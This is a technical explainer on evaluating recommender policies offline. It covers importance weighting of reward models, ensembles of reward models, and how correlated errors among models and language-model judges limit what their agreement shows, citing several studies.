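If the evaluator knows which policies to compare, they can train the reward model to be more accurate on the items those policies would show. The standard way is to weight each logged event by w = π(a|x)/π0(a|x), the same ratio that IPS applies to rewards. Suppose a target policy shows the thriller and the comedy half the time each. Each of the 50 comedy events gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and each of the 950 thriller events gets 0.50/0.95 = 0.53. The total weight is 500 for each film, which matches the target policy's proportions.

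Suppose the model is too simple to distinguish the two films, so it makes one prediction for both. It predicts 0.097 when trained on the unweighted log and 0.07, the target policy's exact value, when trained on the weighted log. A model with a separate prediction for each film would learn 0.10 and 0.04 from either log. Reweighting therefore helps when a model has to trade accuracy on some items for accuracy on others, and that trade-off is hard to avoid with a large catalogue.

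Reweighting also reduces the amount of information in the data. A common measure of how much is left is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Here it is 190, so the 1,000 weighted events carry about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones. Reweighting can't help with a policy that shows the documentary, because there are no documentary events to weight.

Radwan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Ads Ranking Models through Domain Adaptation*, adapted reward models to candidate policies for ranking advertisements at Meta. A simulator runs every candidate on the same requests and collects the advertisements it would show. The reward model then estimates each candidate's lift, meaning its value minus the current policy's value. The error in the lift is an average over logged events of the prediction error multiplied by w − 1, so they weight each event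 by

Σ_k |w_k − 1| + β Σ_{k<k'} |w_k − w_k'|

where w_k is the ratio for candidate k, and β sets how much the second sum matters. An advertisement that every policy shows equally often gets a weight of zero, because an error on it can't change any comparison. The first sum emphasises advertisements where a candidate differs from the current policy, and the second emphasises those where two candidates differ from each other.

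To assess the method, Radwan and colleagues divided each candidate's estimated lift by its true lift, then divided the spread of these ratios by their average. A model that recovered exactly half of every lift would have a spread of zero and would rank the candidates correctly. On synthetic data with three candidates, their weighted model beat both IPS and an unweighted model. On a completed A/B test of seven variants, weighting improved the measure by 17.6%, but they don't report whether the weighted model picked the best variant. All seven variants had beaten the existing policy, so the test couldn't show whether the model would detect a harmful variant.

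In a large advertising system, the ratio w is hard to compute. Auctions, audience targeting and business rules all affect which advertisement a user sees, so the operator doesn't know the probability that a given advertisement will appear. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) estimate the ratio with a classifier. They run each candidate policy on the logged contexts and record the advertisements it would choose. They then train the classifier to predict which policy produced a given pair of context and advertisement. If the classifier gives a pair a probability of 0.3 of coming from a candidate and 0.1 of coming from the logging policy, the estimated ratio is 3. They average the ratios over all candidates, cap large values, and train one reward model with the resulting weights. That model scores every candidate by the direct method.

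They tested this in a simulator with 10,000 users and 1,000 advertisements, where they could calculate the true value of every policy. Each of the 350 trials had 70,000 logged events, of which 20,000 went to training the reward model. A trial had up to six candidates, worth between about 0.95 and 1.20 times as much as the logging policy. The table shows how often the best candidate got the highest score, with the average percentage error in the estimated values in brackets:

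| Overlap with the log | Unweighted model | One weighted model for all candidates | A separate weighted model for each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67% (7.20) | 81% (2.65) | 75% (3.61) |
| Medium | 87% (2.58) | 91% (1.94) | 83% (2.80) |
| High | 96% (1.59) | 98% (1.86) | 90% (2.32) |

Weighting helped most when overlap was low. More surprisingly, a shared model beat separate models, each trained for its own candidate. The formula for comparing two policies suggests a reason. If two candidates show the same advertisement to the same user, a shared model makes the same error for both and it cancels, but separate models can make different errors. The simulator also made the task easier because its log recorded each advertisement's exact expected reward instead of a noisy click.

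Malmir and colleagues then used production data from six policies. Each had served part of the live traffic, so its observed click rate gave its true value. In each of 50 random subsamples, the evaluator had to pick the best of five candidates. The shared weighted model did so 40% of the time, the unweighted model 36%, and the separate models 24%, against 20% for a random choice. The average errors in the estimated values were 11.56%, 14.10% and 12.43%, respectively.

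The gain from 36% to 40% amounts to two more subsamples out of 50, all drawn from the same data, so it is weak evidence that weighting improves selection. The candidates were also nearly tied. The weighted model's top candidate led the next by only 0.15% on average, and their order reversed in 24 subsamples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that these candidates should go to a live test.

Distribution shift may not have been the main problem in this data. The unweighted model's error was 14.40% for the logging policy, whose advertisements it had trained on, and between 13.30% and 15.19% for the candidate policies. Something else, such as poor calibration, must explain the error on the logging policy and may also explain much of the error on the candidates.

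More logged data won't remove all of the error either. Malmir and colleagues derive an upper bound on the direct method's error that has three parts. The first comes from the model's errors where the log has good coverage, the second from the finite number of contexts used for scoring, and the third from the cold-start mass, which is the share of a candidate's recommendations that the log barely covers. With ideal training and unlimited data, only the cold-start part remains, and the loss from choosing the wrong candidate is at most twice the largest cold-start mass times the maximum reward. They propose trusting the offline choice if this limit is within the loss the operator will accept, and running an A/B test otherwise.

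This rule is so cautious that an operator following it would test almost everything live. In the simulator's high-overlap trials, the average cold-start mass was about 12%. With a maximum reward of 1, the limit is therefore at least 0.24, while a randomly chosen advertisement earns only 0.15 on average. The weighted model's actual loss in those trials was zero to four decimal places.

Measuring overlap is unreliable if the classifier lacks the right inputs. When Malmir and colleagues hid all the advertisement features, the classifier could no longer distinguish the policies, so every event got the same weight. The effective sample size rose from 59% of the events to 100%, which would normally indicate perfect overlap, but the weighted model's success at picking the best candidate fell from 90% to 84%.

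The weighting also assumes that a given user responds to a given advertisement in the same way, on average, whichever policy shows it. Overlap measures can't check this assumption. It can fail if a new policy moves the advertisement to a more visible position, or if the logging policy chose its audience using information that the reward model lacks. The logged rewards are then wrong for the new policy, and no choice of weights can correct them.

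## How is an ensemble of reward models built and read?

A single reward model gives a policy one score, with no indication of how wrong it might be. In the two-segment example, the new policy's lead depended on a prediction of 0.50 for item 3, which nobody in segment B had seen. If the evaluator trains four more models on the same log, and they fit it equally well but disagree widely about item 3, then the log doesn't determine how segment B would respond, and the lead is doubtful. An ensemble can reveal this uncertainty to an extent that depends on how its members differ and how the evaluator combines their predictions.

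### Disagreement between recommender models

Models with the same design and training data can make quite different predictions. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022) reports that duplicate models can have identical average loss but still differ greatly on individual examples. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022) describes models that have similar overall metrics but give conflicting recommendations.

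The effect can be large in drug screening, where a model also ranks a catalogue for each query. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) compares three copies of one model that differ only in the training seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Their average precision on test data ranged from 0.908 to 0.922. Yet when two copies each picked ten molecules from a catalogue of 468, their lists shared 2.2 molecules on average.

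In *Beyond Point Estimate*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured this disagreement in recommenders and looked for its sources. They trained ensembles of 100 small neural networks to predict film ratings in MovieLens and ad clicks in Criteo, a dataset of about 40 million advertising events. For each test example, they divided the standard deviation of the 100 predictions by their mean. The table shows the average of this ratio as "spread", along with the squared error of the ensemble's mean prediction.

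| What differs between members | MovieLens spread | MovieLens squared error | Criteo spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.798 | 0% |
| Initial weights | 5.8% | 0.757 | 16.3% |
| Order of training data | 4.4% | 0.767 | 20.7% |
| Which 1% of the data is left out | 4.5% | 0.772 | 22.9% |
| All three | 6.1% | 0.746 | 23.6% |

The sources of variation overlap. On MovieLens, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.195 stars, and varying only the data order gave 0.143. If the two effects were independent, varying both would give 0.242, but it gave only 0.194. Leaving out 1% of the data also had a surprisingly large effect. That 1% can hardly contain so much information about users, so leaving it out probably acts like reshuffling, by changing which events the network processes together.

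Averaging also makes the predictions more accurate. The average squared error of the individual members equals the squared error of their mean prediction plus the variance between them. With all three sources, the members' average squared error is about 0.746 + 0.045 = 0.791, close to the 0.798 of the single model in the first row. However, the test events came from the same logs as the training events, so the experiment doesn't show how much the members would disagree about items that only a new policy would recommend.

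### Ways to make members differ

Changing the seed is the easiest way to get a different member. The evaluator can also change the data or the model:

| Change between members | Cost beyond training each member | What the members still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | None | Log, inputs and architecture |
| Resampled users | Less varied data for each member | Logging policy, inputs and architecture |
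| Time window | Less data, some of it out of date | Inputs, architecture and usually much of the catalogue |
| Inputs | Another set of features to maintain | Log |
| Architecture | Design and tuning work | Log and inputs |
| Pretraining | Another pretraining run, or a second pretrained model | Logged rewards |

The evaluator resamples users for each member by drawing as many as the log contains, with replacement, and trains the member on all of those users' events. Each member's data includes about 63% of the users, some more than once. If the evaluator drew individual events instead, nearly every active user would appear in every member's data, so the members would differ too little in whose tastes they learned.

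*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) compares how much random seeds and resampled data each contribute to disagreement among models. Jain and Bates made several reweighted versions of a dataset and trained a group of models with different seeds on each version. Disagreement within a group comes from the seeds, and disagreement between the groups' average predictions comes from the data. Across several classification tasks, the seeds accounted for most of the total disagreement. An ensemble that varies only the seed may therefore capture most of what an ensemble with resampling would. But their theory assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities, and they did not test on recommendation logs with missing items.

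For an item missing from the log, changing the inputs or the pretraining probably matters more than changing the seed, because it changes what a member assumes the item resembles, which a new seed does not. One member might predict the reward for a documentary from its synopsis and cast, and another from the viewing habits of people who watch similar films. Training members on different time windows needs more care. If tastes have changed, a member trained on last winter's events and one trained on this summer's can disagree because each is accurate for its own period.

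However the ensemble is built, it should be used to score contexts that no member was trained on. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of brain scans, trains all three members of one ensemble on the same fixed split for this reason. In its five-fold ensemble, a case that one member has not seen is training data for others, so the members' disagreement about it is harder to interpret.

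### Costs and cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of M separate models needs M training runs, M stored models and M predictions for every item scored. The brain-scan study stopped at three members because each took about 29 hours to train. Prediction is less of a problem for a judge because it runs offline, with no user waiting. Scoring two policies on 100,000 contexts with five members takes a million predictions if one item is sampled from each policy per context.

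Training takes less computation if the members share most of a network. A shared body turns the context and item into a list of numbers, and several small heads each predict the reward from that list. If the body accounts for 98% of one complete model's computation, a shared body with five heads needs 1.08 times the computation of that model, while five separate models need five times. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares such methods for language-model rewards, describes a version with a penalty that pulls each head towards its own random starting point. This keeps the heads from becoming alike where the data provide little information. The heads still depend on the same body, so they cannot recover information that it discards.

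Another option is to give each member a low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a large frozen model, so that members differ in the body as well as the head. *RewardUQ* finds that the size and initialisation of the underlying model affect results most, and suggests that much earlier work would have done better to start from models already tuned for reward modelling. We don't know whether this applies to recommenders, but it is a reason to choose the body carefully before adding heads.

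Dropout needs only one trained model. The evaluator switches off a random set of neurons, makes a prediction, and repeats this many times. Chen and colleagues found that the spread of these predictions correlated weakly with the spread of a real ensemble across examples, at 0.25 on MovieLens and 0.37 on Criteo. They got better results by training a second network to predict the ensemble's spread from one model's neuron activations. For ensembles that varied the initial weights and data order, the second network's predictions explained 55% of the variation in spread on MovieLens and 81% on Criteo. This method saves computation later, but the evaluator must first train the full ensemble to supply the training labels.

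### Lack of data and randomness in behaviour

Ensemble members can disagree because the data are consistent with several answers. Their disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. It doesn't measure aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in how users respond.

Suppose five members all predict that Mara has a 0.5 chance of clicking on a thriller, but for a comedy they predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In both cases, the mean prediction is 0.5 and the variance of a click is 0.25. For the thriller, all of that variance is randomness in Mara's behaviour. For the comedy, 0.17 is the average randomness that the members predict and 0.08 is the variance between their predictions. Policy value is an average over many users, so the randomness of individual clicks largely cancels out, but errors in the predicted click rates do not.

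*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) further divides lack of knowledge by what would remove it. More evenings under the film service's logging policy would improve the estimate for the comedy, but only a change of policy, such as a few hundred random showings, would improve the estimate for the documentary. Young also proves that very rare exposure hardly helps. If the needed kind of event makes up a share η of the log, the log needs at least roughly 1/η events to reduce the uncertainty appreciably.

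How strongly the members disagree about the documentary depends on how the evaluator trains them. In a disjoint linear model, which has separate weights for each film, training never fits the documentary's weights to any response. If nothing else changes them, each member keeps its random initial weights, and doubling their scale doubles the disagreement. If the evaluator uses weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights during training, the documentary's weights approach zero in every member and the disagreement vanishes, even though users' response to the documentary is just as unknown.

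Young proves a general version of each case. For models that fit their training data exactly, the variance between members depends on the scale of the initial weights and on how much of the new input lies outside what the training inputs cover. For models that learn to predict across many datasets, consistent training removes the disagreement without changing the true uncertainty. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate of uncertainty fell a thousandfold while the true uncertainty stayed flat.

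This is compatible with the more favourable result of Jain and Bates, because their theory covers cases where the answer could eventually be learned from more data of the same kind. Disagreement is therefore most informative where the log has some relevant events but not many. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on engineering models, warns against treating disagreement as total uncertainty or as a calibrated error interval.

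### Comparing policies within each member

To compare policies, the evaluator first applies the direct method separately with each member m, which gives each policy a score V̂_m(π). All members should score the same contexts and, if the evaluator samples items from the policies, the same draws. The evaluator then subtracts the old policy's score from the new policy's within each member, giving D_m = V̂_m(π_new) − V̂_m(π_old), and looks at how the D_m vary. Here is the two-segment example with five members:

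| Member | Old policy | New policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.016 |

Every member scores the new policy higher than the old one, although the two policies' scores overlap across members. Member 2 gives the old policy 0.39, and member 4 gives the new one 0.36. Member 2 predicts high rewards for both policies and member 4 predicts low rewards for both, and subtracting one policy's score from the other's within each member removes these shared shifts. Treating the two columns as independent would give a standard deviation of 0.038 for the difference, more than twice the correct 0.016.

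The spread is also about eleven times the standard error of 0.0014 from sampling 10,000 contexts, so scoring more contexts would do little to show which policy is better.

Pinterest uses a related form of pairing. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes estimating the candidate and production policies on the same held-out logs and subtracting one estimate from the other. These are replay estimates, so they are paired by request and don't involve an ensemble of reward models.

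### Why item-level disagreement is misleading

The uncertainty of a policy's score depends on how each member's errors are correlated across contexts, so averaging the members' disagreement about each recommended item does not measure it. Suppose the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.10 in each of 10,000 contexts. If a member's errors in different contexts were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the policy's score would have a standard deviation of 0.10/√10,000 = 0.001. If each member made the same error in every context, the standard deviation would be 0.10. With a correlation of just 0.05 between any two contexts, it would be 0.022. The item-level average would then be more than four times too high, and the figure that assumes independence would be too low by a factor of 22.

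A member's errors are almost always correlated to some extent. If it overestimates item 3 for one user in segment B, it will probably do so for all 5,000, because they are similar users seeing the same item, so the 5,000 errors are effectively one error repeated. Computing each member's complete score for a policy before comparing members accounts for this correlation, because the score includes all of that member's errors. Subtracting a member's scores for the two policies then cancels its errors on the recommendations they share, which item-level disagreement would still count.

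Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in ranked lists. In *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?*, they tested whether a model's uncertainty predicts how accurate its recommendations are. On synthetic data, the total variance of the item scores was almost unrelated to accuracy (correlations of 0.02 and 0.03). They then used the means and variances of the scores to calculate how likely the model was to produce its chosen ranking. Uncertainty about the ranking had correlations of −0.23 and −0.30 with accuracy, so less certain rankings tended to be less accurate.

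Li, Guo and colleagues also tried the ranking measure with five recommenders on six real datasets. It worked less well with variances from five separately trained models than with either of two methods that use a single model. The average correlation with accuracy, with the sign reversed, was 0.17 for the ensemble, 0.20 for dropout and 0.22 for a Bayesian final layer. They blame instability between the separately trained models. Their formula may also contribute, because it adds the variances of two items as if the errors were independent and so ignores correlations that an ensemble can measure. They were predicting agreement with withheld events for each user, so the result doesn't show which method would judge policies best.

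### Combining the members' verdicts

The evaluator still has to turn the five differences into a decision. The common rules give similar answers when the members agree and very different ones when a member dissents. This table applies them to the original differences and then to a version in which member 5 predicts −0.10 instead of 0.02:

| Rule | Original members | With one dissenter |
|---|---|---|
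| Mean | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| Median | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Minimum | 0.020 | −0.100 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.024 | −0.050 |
| Mean minus two standard deviations | 0.008 | −0.116 |
| Share preferring the new policy | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The mean is the natural choice for estimating the size of the improvement, and it is the only rule here that uses every member's value without adding a penalty. The median ignores the outlying estimate of −0.10, which is useful if that member's training failed but a mistake if that member alone has the input that shows why segment B would dislike item 3. Before choosing between the mean and the median, the evaluator should find out which items and users produce the −0.10.

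Using the minimum favours the old policy, because the new one has to score higher under every member. The rule becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If members' differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.016, the lowest of five is about 0.021 on average, the lowest of twenty about 0.010, and the lowest of a hundred about zero. Results from ensembles of different sizes are therefore not comparable under this rule. The evaluator should calculate the difference between the policies for each member, then take the minimum of those differences. Taking the minimum separately for each item combines predictions from different members into a set that may not resemble any single member's predictions.

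Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation makes the degree of caution explicit, and the expected result doesn't keep falling as members are added. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) uses this kind of penalty on predicted rewards when training recommendation policies. *Pessimistic Reward Models for Off-Policy Learning in Recommendation* (2021) takes a similar approach without an ensemble, using the exact variance formula for a single ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. For comparing two policies, the penalty should apply to the spread of the differences between their estimated values, because penalising each policy's own spread would count errors that cancel in the comparison.

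With five members, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. If the differences are normally distributed, a sample value of 0.016 has a 95% interval of 0.009 to 0.045 for the true value. Depending on where the true value falls in that range, subtracting two standard deviations could leave a clear gain or a clear loss. Chen and colleagues found that estimates from 100 members still differed by about 7% on average from those of 1,000 members.

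The share of members that predict a gain is easy to explain, but it ignores the size of each difference. Four members predicting a gain of 0.001 would outvote one predicting a loss of 0.10. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) also notes that with five seeds, a two-sided sign test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold, even if all five agree. If each member were equally likely to rate either policy higher, all five would agree with probability 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625. Six members in agreement would reach the threshold, at 0.031. Even then, the test would only show that this training procedure tends to produce models that rate the new policy higher, possibly because of an error that all the members share.

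### How much extra members help

A short derivation shows how shared errors limit what averaging can do. Let each member's error in the difference between two policies have standard deviation σ, and let any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by M²:

Var(average error) = [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²]/M² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

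The second term shrinks as the ensemble grows, but ρσ² remains. With σ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.6, averaging five members reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.050 to 0.041, and averaging infinitely many reduces it only to 0.039. So after five members, adding more of the same kind reduces the error very little.

Making the members less alike helps more than adding members. If ρ falls to 0.3, five members give an error of 0.033, which is lower than any number of members can reach at ρ = 0.6. But the changes that reduce ρ can make each member worse. If training on smaller, more varied datasets raises σ to 0.07, five members with ρ = 0.3 give an error of 0.046, which is worse than the original five.

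The evaluator can't read ρ from the ensemble itself. On average, the variance between members is σ²(1 − ρ), which leaves out the part of the error that they share. The spread of 0.016 in the two-segment example is therefore compatible with very different levels of accuracy:

| Assumed correlation ρ | Implied error σ of one member | Standard deviation of the average's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
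| 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

The first row is the usual standard error, 0.016/√5, and the predicted gain of 0.04 is more than five times as large. This standard error is correct only if the members' errors are independent, which is implausible for models trained on the same log. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the gain is smaller than one standard error, even though the five predictions are the same.

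### Sets of models with different aims

Some systems combine reward models that each predict something different, so they are not an ensemble in this sense. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommendation ranker that Netflix built on a language model. Some of its reward models estimate how strongly a viewing event is associated with longer-term outcomes, such as members returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. Others adjust the balance between films, series, games and live events, or between new and old titles. Netflix combines their outputs into one weight for each training example, so that the ranker learns more from the events the company values most.

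Suppose one model predicts that a new policy will raise long-term satisfaction by 0.04, and another predicts that it will reduce exploration of the catalogue by 0.02. Both can be correct, because they predict different outcomes. Their average is 0.01, but that number depends on an arbitrary choice of equal weights and perhaps combines incompatible units. The gap between them doesn't measure uncertainty either. With unlimited, well-collected data, members of an ensemble should converge if their designs are flexible enough, but models of satisfaction and exploration would still give different predictions. Netflix has to decide how much exploration to give up for satisfaction, however much data it has on either one.

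An evaluator with several aims can measure uncertainty by building an ensemble for each. With three aims and five members per aim, that takes fifteen models, or fewer if they share layers. The first member of the combined judge takes the first model for each aim and adds their predicted differences using fixed weights. The other four members are built the same way with the same weights, so the spread of the five totals reflects disagreement about the predictions. If the models for different aims share training data, the evaluator should group those trained on the same resample of users, so that errors common to several aims enter the same total.

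## When do all the models agree and still err?

The members of an ensemble may agree because the log settles the question or because they all make the same mistake. To separate the two, write D for the true difference between two policies and D_m for the difference that member m predicts:

D_m = D + C + U_m

C is the common error, meaning the average error of all the models that the same training procedure could produce from the log. U_m is the member's own error, which comes from its seed or its resample of users. Averaging M members gives

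average of D_m = D + C + (1/M) Σ_m U_m

The last term shrinks as the ensemble grows, but C stays the same size, which is why the variance formula for an ensemble has a part that extra members can't reduce. C moves every member by the same amount, so the spread between members depends only on their individual errors.

### Five members, one mistake

In the two-segment example, every member favoured the new policy. Suppose that all five predict 0.50 for item 3 in segment B, but only 40% of those users would finish it. Segment B is half the audience, so each member overstates the new policy's advantage by 0.05. The members also make smaller errors of their own on the other three predictions:

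| Member | True difference | Common error | Own error | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.02 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.01 | +0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | −0.01 | +0.05 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.01 | +0.05 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mean | −0.01 | +0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |

The common error makes all five members wrongly rate the new policy above the old one, when only member 1 would have done so otherwise. Averaging cancels the members' own errors, which sum to zero, but the result is still 0.05 too high. Comparing the policies within each member doesn't help either, because the old policy never shows item 3, so its estimate has no matching error to subtract.

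The cautious rules also fail. The minimum is 0.02 and the mean minus two standard deviations is 0.008, so both rules choose the new policy. A penalty of more than about 2.5 standard deviations would reject it, but the five predictions give no basis for choosing that penalty, because their spread would be the same whether the common error were zero or 0.50.

### What recommender models have in common

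One source of common error is chance variation in the logged clicks. Suppose the comedy's true click rate is 6%, but its 50 showings got only 2 clicks. Members that differ only in their seeds will all predict about 4%. If the evaluator instead trains each member on a different resample of users, and each showing went to a different user, the members' predictions will have a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. Their average will still be about 4%, but the spread indicates that the true rate could well be 6%.

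Training models on different resamples doesn't reveal bias in who was exposed to which items. Every resample lacks ratings from people who avoid horror films, so every model overestimates how a wider audience would rate those films. Similarly, an ensemble trained on KuaiRand's normal recommendations could agree closely on watch ratios that are far too high for other viewers.

When ensemble members are trained on a flawed label, they agree more as the log grows, but they still err. For example, if clicks are used as the label for satisfaction, more events bring every member's prediction for a clickbait title closer to its true click rate, so they all overstate satisfaction by the same amount.

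Ensemble members can also err together when they all lack the same input. If none of them takes position as an input, all of them will underestimate the clicks that a film shown in fifth place would get in first place, whatever their architecture. Members that start from the same pretrained model may also share its mistakes.

### How often unanimous judges are wrong

To measure directly the errors that models share, researchers need many cases with known answers. The clearest measurements come from panels of language models that judge text, not from recommenders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

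All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. Every model was wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those, they all gave the same wrong answer. Many of the shared mistakes came from a tendency to see contradictions that most people did not. Even with access to the correct answers, standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

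Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included items that people disagreed on. But shared difficulty explained only 7% of the gap, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) express this loss as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the average of their errors varies as much as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Their ten language-model judges had an average error correlation of 0.206 when choosing the better of two answers, which gives 10/2.85, or about 3.5 independent judges.

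Using more accurate judges didn't solve the problem. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding a judge that differed only in training seed didn't help much either. The errors of two such judges had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added the equivalent of 0.11 of an independent judge to the panel.

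Ignoring this dependence can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers and had ten judges vote on each pair. The difference between the two sets of answers was statistically significant in 79% of the draws when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they counted each pair once. An evaluator of recommenders would make the same mistake by treating predictions from five ensemble members in 10,000 contexts as 50,000 independent observations.

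These correlations can't serve as the ρ for a recommender ensemble. They describe errors on single items, while a policy comparison averages over thousands of contexts. The members of a recommender ensemble also learn from one shared log of user responses, unlike the language models, so they may well have more error in common.

Averaging can still help. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten language-model judges, each scoring one quality of an answer, such as truthfulness or clarity. The average score explained 50% of the variance in simulated human ratings, compared with 35% for the best single judge. Part of that gain probably came from covering more qualities rather than from cancelling errors. When the researchers systematically distorted the judges' scores, the simple average lost up to 40% of its explanatory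 power. Combinations of the scores trained on the simulated ratings were less affected, but training them requires outcome data from outside the ensemble.

### Does disagreement track error?

Even if agreement proves little, disagreement might identify which predictions are likely to be wrong. *RewardUQ* (February 2026) tests this for reward models that predict which of two language-model answers people prefer. It compares four ways of estimating uncertainty:

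- 20 small prediction heads on one frozen language model
- eight low-rank adapters
- 20 predictions from one model with dropout
- a Bayesian linear layer, which calculates uncertainty by formula

The researchers trained each type on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. Each method gave every answer a predicted reward and an interval around it. The researchers called a preference confident if the two answers' intervals didn't overlap. Their main score rewarded confident correct choices and penalised confident wrong ones. They also checked calibration by comparing the predicted probability that people prefer an answer with how often they did.

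The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the training datasets. The average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was usually within 10 percentage points. The average distance by which observed frequencies fell outside the predicted bounds was usually less than 4 points, though it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the largest model. Scores improved less and less as the models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models.

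This is moderately good news for ensembles of language-model reward models, but it is little evidence about the interval around a policy's score. The bounds check penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so a model whose bounds always ran from 0 to 1 would pass it perfectly. The main score also penalises bounds that are too wide, but it applies to single comparisons. A policy's score averages many predictions whose errors are correlated, so good intervals for single predictions don't guarantee a good interval for the average. The test answers also came from a benchmark, and the researchers deliberately left out answers from a policy that had learned to earn high predicted rewards.

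The July 2025 study by Li, Guo and colleagues is closer to the problem because it uses recommenders. For its five-seed ensemble, lists with lower uncertainty tended to have a higher NDCG, but the correlation averaged 0.17 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.33 across combinations of dataset and recommender. When the researchers compared pairs of lists with clearly different uncertainty, the more certain list had the higher NDCG 63.5% of the time for the ensemble, 65.4% for dropout and 66.5% for a Bayesian final layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 62.1% for the model's training loss for each user, which needs no ensemble.

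Uncertainty was also a weaker signal when data was sparse, which is when a judge would need it most. On synthetic data, it predicted accuracy better as the training data became denser. In three of the four real datasets where the researchers compared active and inactive users, the dropout version worked better for active users.

This result does not directly transfer to policy evaluation, for two reasons. The study compares lists that one model produced for different users, whereas a judge has to compare policies, and the researchers leave comparisons between models to future work. The study also measures success on withheld interactions from the same log, so it can't detect errors caused by what the log leaves out.

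KuaiRec allows a stricter test because its responses are nearly complete. In *ROLeR*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) compared a recommender's averaged reward models with those responses and found large errors at every level of reward. They argue that uncertainty estimates from inaccurate reward models will also be unreliable, and replace these estimates with the distance between a user and the most similar users in the log. In *DARLR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), they also object that a fixed uncertainty penalty ignores how good the reward models are.

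This criticism applies only partly to disagreement, because the system that both papers build on measures uncertainty as the largest reward variance that any member predicts, not as the spread between members' predictions.

There is better evidence that disagreement among the models indicates a lack of data. *Epistemic Uncertainty-aware Recommendation Systems via Bayesian Deep Ensemble Learning* (2025) measures the spread of the rating predictions of ten ensemble members. Users with fewer than 22 ratings had 1.9 times as much uncertainty on average. Users whose ratings varied a lot had 1.4 times as much, so some of the spread may reflect erratic tastes rather than missing data.

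Suppose the five members had predicted 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 for item 3 in segment B, and had agreed on everything else. The new policy would still average 0.40 against 0.36 for the old one, but two of the five members would score the old policy higher. The evaluator would know that the decision depended on item 3 and could show that item to a few hundred users. With only the middle member, the evaluator would see a gain of 0.04 and have no reason to look further.

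Agreement is also some evidence that the models are right, though it's far from proof. In Kohli's experiment, the majority was right on 91% of the items where all nine models agreed and on only 63% of the rest. An evaluator who can run only a limited number of live tests could reasonably use more of them on comparisons where the models disagree, as long as some unanimous ones get tested too.

### Testing the ensemble's interval

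An evaluator can test how far to trust an ensemble's interval by holding out part of the log. A simple test sorts predictions on the held-out data by uncertainty and checks whether the more uncertain ones have larger errors. *A Lightweight Method for Modeling Confidence in Recommendations with Learned Beta Distributions* (2023) does this for a single model that predicts its own variance. But the sorting could be perfect even if every prediction were 0.10 too high, so a stronger test measures how often the interval contains the observed reward.

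The hidden part should be a whole block, such as all the comedies or the last month. If the evaluator hides random events instead, the training data will still contain many events with the same films and users, and the test will be much easier than judging a new policy. The evaluator then retrains every member without the block, including any item representations learned from the log, so that information about the hidden films doesn't leak into the predictions. Each member predicts the average reward for the hidden events, and the evaluator compares the members' interval with the average reward logged for those events.

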